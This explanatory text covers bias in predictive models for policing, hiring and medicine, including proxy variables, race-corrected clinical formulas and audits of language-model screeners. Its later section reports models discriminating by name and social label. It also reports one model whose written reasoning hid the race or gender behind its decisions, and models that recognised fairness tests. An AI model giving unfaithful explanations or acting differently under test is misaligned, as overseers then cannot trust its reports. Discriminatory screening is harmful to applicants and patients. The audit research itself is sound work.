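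Researchers can also use outside measurements to estimate what the records leave out. Lum and Isaac used a health survey, and the study of speeding in Florida used data from drivers' phones. Knox and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, researchers would need only two more numbers to calculate the overall effect of race on police force, the totals of white and minority people whom officers encountered. They suggest getting these from traffic cameras. In the hypothetical city, the calculation is 13.3% × 30% − 20% × 10%, so the rate of force is about two percentage points higher for minority people whom officers see than for white people. However, such sources usually provide only totals, which a developer cannot use to train a model. National surveys also tend to have too few respondents to describe a single neighbourhood, and they can miss people without a stable address.

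Hiring is probably the best place for exploration, because an additional interview takes the employer a few hours and does the applicant no harm. One way to explore is to add a bonus to the scores of applicants from groups the employer knows little about. Suppose a firm has interviewed 400 people with a familiar background and found 10% suitable, and 25 people with an unfamiliar background and found 8% suitable. An ordinary model ranks the first group higher. But the standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the figure, is 1.5 percentage points for the first group and 5.4 for the second. Adding one standard error to each gives 11.5% and 13.4%, so the firm interviews more people from the second group. If the true figure for that group is 8%, the bonus shrinks as interviews accumulate, and after 400 the score is only 9.4%. If the true figure is 12%, the firm has found good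 applicants it would otherwise have kept rejecting.

Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman tested this approach in *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), using applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. They compared the interview choices of the company's screeners with those of an ordinary model and a model with an exploration bonus. Both models chose applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the screeners chose. But the ordinary model selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the screeners did, while the exploring model selected more. At least in this company, exploration did not require a trade-off between the hiring rate and diversity.

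The researchers faced selective labels themselves, because their data came from past applications and showed the outcome only for applicants the company had interviewed. They used differences in leniency between screeners to estimate what would have happened to the rest. Their main measure of quality was whether the company hired someone, which reflects the interviewers' preferences as well as the applicant's ability. An employer that ran such a model could check this measure by following the work of the people it hired through exploration, but that would take a year or more and would still leave out everyone the interviewers turned down.

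## Choosing which facts the model may use

After choosing a label and working out who is missing from the data, a developer decides which of the remaining columns to use as inputs. Two popular remedies for bias at this stage are to delete sensitive facts, such as sex and race, and to add facts about people's circumstances, such as income or neighbourhood, to restore some of the missing context. Either can help, but either can also leave the model just as biased or more biased.

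### Deleting sex from a résumé

In 2014 Amazon began building programs that gave job applicants between one and five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes the project from the accounts of five people who knew about it. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise some 50,000 terms from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not rating men and women alike for technical jobs. It marked down résumés that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

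Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but it had no guarantee that the models would not use others. It disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

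Geiger, Cope and colleagues say in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) that Amazon deliberately left gender out of the inputs and used managers' past hiring decisions as the labels. Dastin's report includes neither detail, so the usual explanation, that the tool copied biased managers, is plausible but unconfirmed.

Editing out a few words was unlikely to work, because Amazon's models used 50,000 terms and many weak proxy variables can add up to a strong one. Suppose half of all applicants are women, and each of ten words is 1.5 times as common on women's résumés as on men's, independently of the others. A résumé with one of these words has a 60% chance of being a woman's. A résumé with all ten has a 98% chance, because the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If the developer deletes one of the words, the other nine still give a 97% chance.

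### Race in medical images

A developer can find and delete proxy words in a résumé, but the proxy variables in a medical image may be invisible. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained models that predicted patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, mammograms and other scans with high accuracy. They then checked whether an obvious factor explained this accuracy. Body-mass index alone scored 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the X-ray models still scored 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar body-mass index. For mammograms, age and breast density together scored 0.61, while the image models scored 0.81.

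An earlier version of the paper, *Reading Race* (2021), reported that the models could identify a patient's race even from cropped or degraded images, although human experts could not. If a model used race to misdiagnose every Black patient, a radiologist looking at the same images could not tell.

Later researchers have tried to find out whether that warning comes true. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) points out that a model can encode a patient's demographics without using them to predict disease, and that when it does use them, the reason may be shared biology. A model may use age, for example, because many diseases are more common in older people.

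Researchers can test whether a model relies on demographic information by removing that information and seeing what changes. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) erased the traces of sex, race and age that a simple linear formula could detect in three ready-made image models. This reduced the gaps between age groups in how often a model called sick patients healthy, though a more flexible model might still detect traces that a linear formula cannot. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering the training images also made race harder to detect and improved fairness. But in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models corrected to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on data from elsewhere.

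The largest of these studies suggests that hidden information about race may be the wrong thing to look for first. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals that record race. No model at either hospital ranked patients significantly better in one racial group than in another. However, false positive rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 of the models at one hospital, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other hospital, they differed significantly in 54 models, with a median gap of 6.

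Both results can be true. If a model gives everyone in one group a score five points too high, it still ranks the people within that group correctly, but more of its healthy members score above a cut-off shared with other groups. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern in 299 further models, including some trained with X-ray reports from which they had removed demographic terms. They suggest examining the cut-off for each group before retraining, which a hospital could not do for racial groups if it had deleted race from its files.

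### When an extra fact makes predictions worse

The opposite remedy rests on a common belief among developers that more data cannot hurt. They expect a useful input to improve the predictions and the model to learn during training to ignore a useless one. In Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024), Julian Nyarko gives sunspots, shoe size and the price of coffee as examples of inputs this reasoning would allow.

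The reasoning is sound for predicting the label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved exactly when it fails for the true outcome. As before, *Y* is the true outcome and *Y′* the label. Let *X* be the inputs already in the model and *Z* the input that the developer might add. The simple model gives each person the score *S* = E[*Y′* | *X*], and the full model gives the score *F* = E[*Y′* | *X*, *Z*]. Then

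E[(*F* − *Y*)²] − E[(*S* − *Y*)²] = E[Var(*Y′* | *X*)] − E[Var(*Y′* | *X*, *Z*)] − 2E[Cov(*F*, *Y* | *X*)].

The left-hand side is the increase in squared error on the truth from adding *Z*. The first two terms on the right give how much *Z* improves predictions of the label, which is never negative. If, among people with the same *X*, those with higher full scores also tend to have higher true outcomes, the covariance in the last term is positive and can outweigh the first two terms. If the covariance is zero or negative, adding an informative *Z* must make predictions of the truth worse, and the harm grows as *Z* improves predictions of the label.

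Their model of arrests shows how this can happen. It has five quantities: how heavily police patrol a person's neighbourhood, the person's past and future criminal behaviour, and their past and future arrests. All have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, as in World A. Neighbourhood and behaviour each affect arrests with a strength of 0.4, and the correlation between past and future behaviour is also 0.4.

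Multiplying the strengths along each path between two quantities, and adding up the paths, gives their correlation.

- Neighbourhood has a correlation of 0.4 with past arrests, 0.4 with future arrests and 0 with future behaviour.
- Past arrests have a correlation of 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.224 with future arrests, the first part through neighbourhood and the second through behaviour.
- Past arrests have a correlation of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 with future behaviour.

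A model that predicts future arrests from past arrests alone gives past arrests a weight of 0.224. Its mean squared error is 1 − 0.224² = 0.950 on arrests and 1 + 0.224² − 2 × 0.224 × 0.16 = 0.978 on behaviour.

When the developer adds neighbourhood, the weight on neighbourhood is (0.4 − 0.224 × 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4²) = 0.370, and the weight on past arrests falls to (0.224 − 0.4 × 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4²) = 0.076. The error on arrests is then 1 − (0.076 × 0.224 + 0.370 × 0.4) = 0.835. The variance of the scores is 0.165, so the error on behaviour is 1 + 0.165 − 2 × 0.076 × 0.16 = 1.140. The last row of the table gives the weights a developer would get by training on behaviour itself.

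| Model | Weight on past arrests | Weight on neighbourhood | Error on arrests | Error on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past arrests only, trained on arrests | 0.224 | none | 0.950 | 0.978 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood, trained on arrests | 0.076 | +0.370 | 0.835 | 1.140 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood, trained on behaviour | 0.190 | −0.076 | 1.006 | 0.970 |

Giving everyone the average score would produce an error of 1. Adding neighbourhood therefore makes the model worse at predicting behaviour than having no records at all, although every test against arrests would show an improvement. The model that best predicts behaviour does worse than giving everyone the average score when tested against arrests.

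A model that predicts offending from past arrests should put a negative weight on living in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If two people have the same arrest record, the one from the more heavily policed neighbourhood probably committed fewer offences to get it, and so will probably commit fewer in future. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again, so a model trained to predict arrests raises their risk score instead of lowering it.

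When the full score is a straight-line function of *Z*, as it is here, the theorem reduces to a simpler test. Write *c* for the weight that the model learns for *Z*, *b* for the right weight and *V* for the average variance of *Z* among people with the same *X*. The increase in error on the truth is

*V* × *c* × (*c* − 2*b*).

With *V* = 0.84, this gives 0.84 × 0.370 × (0.370 + 0.152) = 0.162, which matches the difference between 1.140 and 0.978. Leaving the input out is better whenever the right weight is less than half the learned weight or has the opposite sign. The developer can therefore be better off without neighbourhood even if it affects behaviour. With the other parameters unchanged, adding it helps only if its effect on behaviour exceeds about 0.38, which is nearly as strong as its effect on arrests.

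Nobody knows the right weight for real defendants. In their simulation with felony arrests, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore tried a range of assumptions. They gave each person a chance of reoffending of

logit⁻¹(−1 − age ÷ 100 + past arrests ÷ 2 + *ρZ*),

where *Z* is 1 for people arrested in a heavily policed area and 0 for others, and logit⁻¹ converts any number into a probability. A 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of reoffending if *Z* is 0. In a heavily policed area, the chance is 31% if *ρ* is −0.5 and 55% if *ρ* is 0.5. The model without the area predicted reoffending better when *ρ* was negative, and the model with it did better when *ρ* was sufficiently positive. A developer who adds neighbourhood to an arrest model is betting that *ρ* is well above zero.

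### The health data again

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on the data from the health-cost study, which include a measure of need. They kept future cost as the label and trained two models. The full model used 150 inputs covering demographics, current health and past medical spending, while the simple model used only the 128 that described current health. They then tested how well each model identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

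The model with 128 inputs found more of these patients and enrolled more Black patients at every programme size. Past spending predicts future spending very well, but it also brings the effects of whatever kept a patient from getting care into the prediction. Someone who cannot change the label can therefore still reduce the bias by removing inputs that mainly explain the gap between the label and the truth. One weakness of the evidence is that the public version of the data is synthetic, generated to resemble the real records.

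### Describing applicants with a rubric

Developers can use the theorem to decide when to leave an input out, but it does not help much with essays or reference letters, which have no separate columns to drop. Developers usually convert such documents into embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tried replacing these embeddings with a list of facts that experts consider relevant.

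The researchers used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had given each applicant between 4 and 20 points, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. They then created biased labels by adding an average of *b* points to each man's score and subtracting the same from each woman's, with random noise. They varied *b* from 0 to 2.5.

With ordinary embeddings, the models had no column for gender, but a model could still tell men's applications from women's almost perfectly (0.996). When the researchers swapped the names, pronouns and other gender cues in an application, the estimated probability that the applicant was male changed by 0.91 on average. A model trained on the biased scores therefore reproduces about 91% of the gap between men and women that the researchers had added. When *b* reached 2.5, a programme admitting the top 20% would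 have taken almost no women.

Removing names, pronouns and similar cues before creating the embeddings only reduced the accuracy of guessing gender from them to 0.813. Isley and colleagues also made every number in the embeddings uncorrelated with gender. This moved the gender mix of the admitted class closer to that of the applicants, even though the women in this pool were stronger on average. The class also had lower original scores than the one chosen with the rubric.

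The rubric had 396 items, of which 335 came from transcripts, 39 from recommendation letters, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés. They included the grade in microeconomics, the number of years in a given sector and the strength of a recommender's endorsement. A language model read each application and filled in the items, and the researchers trained the prediction model on those alone. Gender was now hard to guess (0.617), and swapping the gender cues made virtually no difference to the scores. At every level of bias, selecting applicants with the rubric produced the most gender-balanced class and the highest original scores of the methods compared. A model given both the rubric and the embeddings predicted the biased labels better and the original scores worse than one given the rubric alone, as the theorem would suggest.

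Unexpectedly, even without any added bias, the model using ordinary embeddings scored the male version of an application 0.64 points lower than the female version, although the uncertainty was large. Isley and colleagues think the embeddings missed something relevant that women in this pool had more of, such as details of academic performance, so the model used gender as a stand-in. They suggest the same could have happened at Amazon. If so, better information about the job might have helped more than better labels, which is a reason not to read the theorem as advice to use as few inputs as possible.

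The experiment probably overstates how well the rubric works. The rubric's items came from the guide that admissions officers use to set their scores, and the researchers treated those scores as correct. The added bias also depended only on gender. When the researchers instead rewarded economics, business and engineering majors, who were mostly men, the rubric model still did not use gender cues. But the quality of the admitted class fell as the reward grew, because the rubric records a student's major. A rubric prevents a model from using irrelevant facts, but the model can still give a relevant one the wrong weight. A rubric also takes many hours of experts' time, and nobody has yet shown that it works as well for hiring.

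### Readings that are less accurate for some patients

A relevant input can still mislead a model if the instrument that measures it is less accurate for some people. Pulse oximeters estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, and their accuracy varies with skin tone. Kulkarni and Visweswaran warn that a model trained on the readings may pass the error on or amplify it, especially if few patients in the data have darker skin.

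Suppose an oximeter is correct for group A but reads three points too high for group B. A patient whose true oxygen level is 93% has a 10% risk of dying, and one whose true level is 90% has a 30% risk. Among 100 patients with a reading of 93%, 80 belong to group A and really are at 93%, so 8 of them die. The other 20 belong to group B and are really at 90%, so 6 of them die. A model given only the reading predicts a 14% risk for all 100, which is four points too high for group A and less than half the true risk for group B.

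Deleting sensitive facts causes the error in this example. If the model were also given each patient's group, it would learn the correct risks of 10% and 30%. This works only because the label, death, does not depend on the oximeter. If the label were a low oxygen reading, it would contain the same error as the input, and no extra input would reveal it. Measured skin tone would be a better input than race, because skin tone varies widely within a race and hospital records often omit race or get it wrong. A more accurate oximeter would be better still, since it would help the doctor as well as the model.

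### Adding social determinants of health

This remedy often requires the facts that hospitals record worst. Social determinants of health are living conditions that affect health, such as income, housing, food and access to care. Razzano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, reviewed 17 American studies that used machine learning to identify these conditions among low-income patients. Sixteen relied on electronic health records. In one study of children with asthma, 41% of poorer children had missing records, compared with 24% of better-off children, and the model made more errors for the poorest group.

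When social information is missing, a model can estimate which patients have social problems. One study used health records to predict which adults with several chronic conditions would report trouble with food, money or housing. The model scored 0.68, which is well above chance but too low to replace asking the patient.

An accurately recorded social fact can still do harm if the label is wrong. Take the earlier example, in which a unit of need leads to $1,000 of care for some patients and $700 for those who have trouble reaching a doctor, and the hospital enrols anyone whose predicted cost is at least $8,000. Suppose the trouble is lack of transport, which affects half of the patients with a need of 10. If the model knows everyone's diagnoses but not who has transport, it predicts $8,500 for all of these patients, so the hospital enrols them all. If the hospital adds transport to the inputs,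 the model correctly predicts $10,000 for patients who have it and $7,000 for those who don't, so the patients without transport lose their places.

If the label were illness, the same fact could raise those patients' scores. A developer should therefore correct the label before adding social inputs, or keep social facts out of the score and use them to decide what help to offer. The second use is rare in research so far. Only one of Razzano's 17 studies evaluated a programme that responded to patients' social problems, in this case by offering financial help to cancer patients. Most of the others focused on identifying risk or building models.

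### Race in clinical formulas

Many medical formulas included race long before machine learning. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek et al., 2025) traces the practice to the spirometer, a mid-19th-century device that measures how much air a person can breathe out. Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician, found that enslaved Black Americans had about 20% lower lung function than free White Americans and presented this as evidence that they were fit for slavery. Later researchers also attributed such differences to biology, without properly considering malnutrition, living conditions or access to care. A 1974 study of asbestos workers reported a 13% difference between Black and White men, and manufacturers built a correction based on it into spirometers around the world.

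The correction changes what counts as normal. Suppose a healthy person of a certain age and height should breathe out 4.0 litres, and doctors investigate anyone below 80% of the expected amount. A patient who breathes out 3.1 litres is at 78%. If the machine lowers the expected amount by 13% because the patient is Black, the same breath counts as 89% and doctors don't investigate. If poor air or past illness caused the average difference, the formula counts the resulting damage as normal.

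Kidney formulas had a similar effect. They estimate kidney function from creatinine in the blood. For Black patients, they raised the result by about 16%, on the theory that Black Americans had more muscle. A Black patient's estimate of 18 became 21, so a clinic that referred patients for a transplant only when their estimate fell below 20 would have made that patient wait. Kidney specialists had removed the adjustment by 2021, and in 2023 American and European lung specialists endorsed formulas that don't use race.

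The change to the lung formulas has helped some Black patients and could harm others, because doctors and employers use the same number for different decisions. A lower reading helps a patient who is claiming compensation but hurts one who needs to appear strong enough for an operation. One study estimated that the change would shorten the wait for a lung transplant by 4.3 days for Black and Asian candidates and lengthen it by 1.1 days for White and Hispanic candidates. Twice as many Black adults might qualify for compensation for lung damage, but more might also fail the lung test for jobs such as firefighting. When researchers gave American surgeons hypothetical cases, the new formulas cut referrals of Black patients for lung cancer surgery from 79% to 53%.

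Some newer scores replace race with area deprivation, a measure of how poor a neighbourhood is. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations for heart disease, published in 2023, leave out race and offer an optional version that includes a deprivation index. Deprivation is a more plausible cause of disease than race, but an area describes a person only crudely. If 30% of an area's residents are poor and have a 16% risk of heart disease, while the rest have an 8% risk, the area average is 10.4%, so a score based on the area underestimates the risk for every poor resident. Razzano treats area deprivation as a proxy for household income, not an equivalent measure. Area deprivation also would not capture discrimination that Black patients face in wealthy areas.

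Supporters of including race argue that it can improve predictions where groups differ in real risk, or where an instrument is less accurate for one group. Omitting it can leave the higher-risk group untreated. Opponents argue that race is a social category and a poor guide to genes or living conditions. A formula that includes it can also make an avoidable difference look natural and discourage doctors from looking for the cause. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality concluded in 2024 that the balance depends on the clinical context. A panel of 14 experts and stakeholders has warned against removing race before examining the effects.

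The case for including race seems strongest when the label is trustworthy, the aim is to inform a patient's own choice, and nobody has recorded the underlying cause. It is weakest when race is used to adjust the definition of healthy, as it was for lung function, or when the label reflects unequal treatment, as cost does. Even then, deleting race may not remove its influence. Horsfall and colleagues note that insurance status and patterns of illness can stand in for it.

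### A rule for each input

A developer can ask the same question about every candidate input, sensitive or not: among people alike in all the model's other inputs, does this fact change the true outcome in the same direction as it changes the label, and by at least half as much? If it does, the input should improve the predictions. If not, the developer should change the label or leave the input out. The one-half threshold comes from the straight-line case above, so it is only a guide for more complicated models.

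| Input | Label | Effect on the label | Likely effect on the true outcome | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed neighbourhood | New arrest | Raises it | None, or slightly lowers offending | Leave out |
| No transport | Cost of care | Lowers it | May raise need | Change the label, or use only to offer help |
| Area deprivation | Heart disease | Raises it | Raises illness | Keep, but prefer facts about the person |
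| The word "women's" | Past hiring decision | Lowers it | No effect on good work | Leave out, and look for other proxies |
| Oximeter reading | Death | Lower readings raise it | Lower oxygen raises risk | Keep, and correct the error by skin tone |

The developer can measure an input's effect on the label from the training data. To measure its effect on the true outcome, the developer can reuse the small sample collected to compare labels, testing the model against the true outcome with and without the input. If nobody can measure the true outcome, someone who knows how the institution works should have to explain why the input would affect it, and the developer should leave out any input that lacks such an explanation. The law may also forbid using sex or race in the score. The developer should still keep those columns in a separate file, because without them nobody can check whether the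 remaining inputs act as proxies for sex or race.

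## Checking language models that read résumés and patient notes

The models described so far learned from tables of records. Employers and hospitals can now give a whole résumé or clinical note to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. They then adjust its answers using examples and human feedback, a stage called post-training. The training text includes histories of segregation and research on unequal medical care, so such a model might seem able to supply the social context that institutional records leave out.

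### Knowing about society and knowing about a patient

Language models have a lot of general knowledge about society. A model can list transport, childcare and unpaid time off as reasons patients miss appointments. But it can't determine whether a particular patient has a car unless someone wrote that down.

Suppose 100 patients at a clinic missed an appointment, and research elsewhere found that 40% of missed appointments are caused by transport problems. A model that has learned this figure can estimate that 40 of the 100 need a lift, but it can't identify which 40, because every file contains only "did not attend". If the clinic offers 40 lifts at random, about 16 will go to patients who need them. A receptionist who phones all 100 patients and asks could find nearly all of those who need a lift.

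The same limit applies to the two districts. A language model can explain how heavy policing inflates arrest counts, but it lacks data on what share of offenders the police catch in District 2, so it can't distinguish World A from World B without making an assumption.

A model that describes discrimination correctly can still discriminate. Its training text includes articles that criticise stereotypes, but also a lot of writing that reflects them. The model can draw on different parts of what it learned when it answers a question about discrimination and when it judges a résumé, and post-training may correct its answers more thoroughly than its judgments. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, give the example of an AI travel agent that books a flight with two stops because of an unstated stereotype about what the user would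 pay. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, cite an experiment in which models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English.

### Changing one detail at a time

A model's answers to questions about discrimination are a poor guide to its decisions, so researchers test the decisions directly. They make copies of a case that differ in one detail, such as the name, a social label or the writing style. They give each copy to the model separately with the same instructions, repeat this over many cases, and compare the decisions pair by pair. Economists developed this method to test employers. In a 2004 experiment, fictitious applicants with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding names.

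In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo 24,024 pairs of applications, each with one White-sounding and one Black-sounding name, and asked whether each applicant should get a phone interview. Both applicants got the same answer in 22,628 pairs. The model chose only the applicant with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap in interview rates is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If the names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with different answers should have split roughly evenly.

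Language models also change some of their answers when nothing in the case has changed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a test in which six models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their decisions on a clinical task when researchers repeated the same request. If a model changes 10% of its decisions when a request is repeated, a 10% change after a name swap is no evidence of bias. Researchers therefore need to measure this background rate first.

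They also need to allow for differences that arise by chance. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in their larger study. At the usual 5% significance level, about 69 of these would look significant even if the models treated everyone alike, so the researchers applied a stricter standard.

Names are an imperfect signal because they also suggest a person's education, income or citizenship. Using several names for each group at least prevents one unusual name from determining the result.

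### Scores, interviews and company details

An, Huang, Lin and Tai ran one of the largest hiring tests, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 and summarised in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). They generated about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills, chose names that signalled race and gender, and had five models score the résumés from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher than equally qualified White men, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. All five models favoured women, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men.

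These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but they matter near a cut-off. If an employer advanced every applicant who scored at least 80, about 35% of the pool, the differences would raise a Black woman's chance of advancing by 1.7 percentage points and lower a Black man's by 1.4. A test of race alone would have largely missed this, because the advantage for Black women nearly cancels the penalty for Black men. With equal numbers of men and women, the average scores of Black and White applicants would differ by less than 0.1 points. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) also found that Black men fared especially badly in some simulated screening systems.

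Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that adding realistic details to a hiring prompt can produce racial gaps in language models' recommendations. They tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and open models, which anyone can download and modify. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. With a simple prompt, the racial gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the three commercial models recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for White candidates with the same résumés.

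Asking the models to reason before deciding removed this gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The largest gaps were about 12 points, and whenever realistic details produced a gap, it favoured Black and female candidates. The gap stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's page, which suggests that those phrases were not the main cause. The researchers also added college affiliations to anonymised résumés and found that models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges, so hiding names would not have been enough to prevent a gap.

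The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's apparent race or gender. Its written reasoning never mentioned either, and instead gave a plausible account of each candidate's skills.

Karvonen and Marks then tried changing the lists of numbers that the open models use internally to represent text. The researchers averaged these lists over texts that signalled White people and over texts that signalled Black people, and used the difference to define a direction **u** (scaled to length 1). They did the same for gender. For each new list **v**, they calculated

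**v′** = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**,

where **v** · **u** is the list's position along that direction and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If texts about White people average 3 and texts about Black people average 1, every text moves to 2, and the rest of its representation stays the same.

This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test and lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It seems more dependable than a warning in the prompt, but an employer needs access to the model's internal numbers to do it, and companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide them. The résumés came from one field, information technology, and the prompts typically had no detailed job description.

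### Why hiring studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the age of the models. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on 6,006 real job postings. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear difference. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

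Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. They suspect that post-training intended to remove bias caused this. The timing in Gao and colleagues' study fits that explanation, but one 2023 model is weak evidence of a trend. Neither study compared the same model before and after post-training. Employers have reason to check for gaps in either direction, especially because a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that the screening company Workday must face class-action discrimination claims.

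The question a model is asked matters too. GPT-3.5 gave women higher scores in the *PNAS Nexus* study but gave men more interviews in the test by Gao and colleagues. Keita and colleagues found that it also estimated higher salaries for men. These studies used different résumés, so the question may not be the only cause of the different results. Still, an employer can't assume that a model that passes one test will pass another.

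Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and gave them to five older models, each acting as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The average salary estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. For GPT-4o mini as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899. Work history, education and skills were identical across the versions of a résumé, but the descriptions of people also differed, so a woman might be "empathetic" and a man "decisive".

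In a further test of 300 résumés and four models, the researchers gave men and women the same descriptions to separate the effect of the descriptions from that of names, titles and pronouns. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. An employer could therefore remove every name and pronoun and still get unequal salary estimates if referees or applicants describe men and women differently.

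*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), the best test of 2026 models, found much smaller effects. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to two open models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, and three commercial ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated, accepted or ranked cases in hiring, lending and medical triage that differed only in the person's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction. In hiring, Black applicants received ratings about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, too small a difference to meet the researchers' standard. Being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic difference did.

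The researchers also found that the models could recognise a test. When four candidates had identical résumés and different names, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that they were hiding a preference. Mixing the names among résumés of different quality gave a more useful result. The models said unprompted that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time, and still showed no clear demographic preference.

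This is good evidence that names alone have little effect on these models in short, simple tasks. It doesn't show that the models would pass Karvonen and Marks's test, because Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts without detailed company descriptions. The study also had only 12 basic cases in each field, and its tests of hiring rankings were much more precise than its tests of lending and triage.

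Most of these studies use American names and racial categories. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes mixed evidence from India. One study found that models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often, while another found no significant effect when researchers changed the caste, region or gender suggested by names in interview transcripts.

### Social labels in medical cases

Researchers have used the same method to test medical advice. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes a study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models more often recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients.

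*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models more often directed patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. Clinical guidelines did not justify the differences. According to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, changing the prompt reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases.

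A model should sometimes take social details into account. Kulkarni and Visweswaran recommend that medical AI consider access to care and living conditions instead of using race as a shortcut. A detail should change a recommendation if it affects the likely diagnosis, how well a treatment will work or whether the patient can follow it, so the same detail may be relevant to only some decisions.

| Detail in the note | Decision it could reasonably change | Decision it should not change by itself |
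|---|---|---|
| Homeless | Whether to prescribe a medicine that needs a fridge | Whether to treat severe pain |
| Low income | Which of two equally effective drugs to prescribe | Whether a head injury needs a scan |
| Speaks little English | Whether to book an interpreter | How urgent chest pain is |
| Transgender | Whether a new drug might interact with hormone treatment | Whether a broken wrist calls for a mental health assessment |

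A developer can test this by putting the practical fact in both copies of a case. If both notes say that the patient cannot keep medicine cold, and only one adds that the patient is homeless, the choice of medicine should be the same. If it differs, someone should have to give a medical reason.

Some studies use patients' outcomes to check models. Young and Matthews cite an audit of emergency triage that used these outcomes to judge whether a change in priority was harmful. It found harmful changes when notes mentioned homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use, but not when they mentioned race, language or insurance, so an audit limited to race would have missed the harmful changes.

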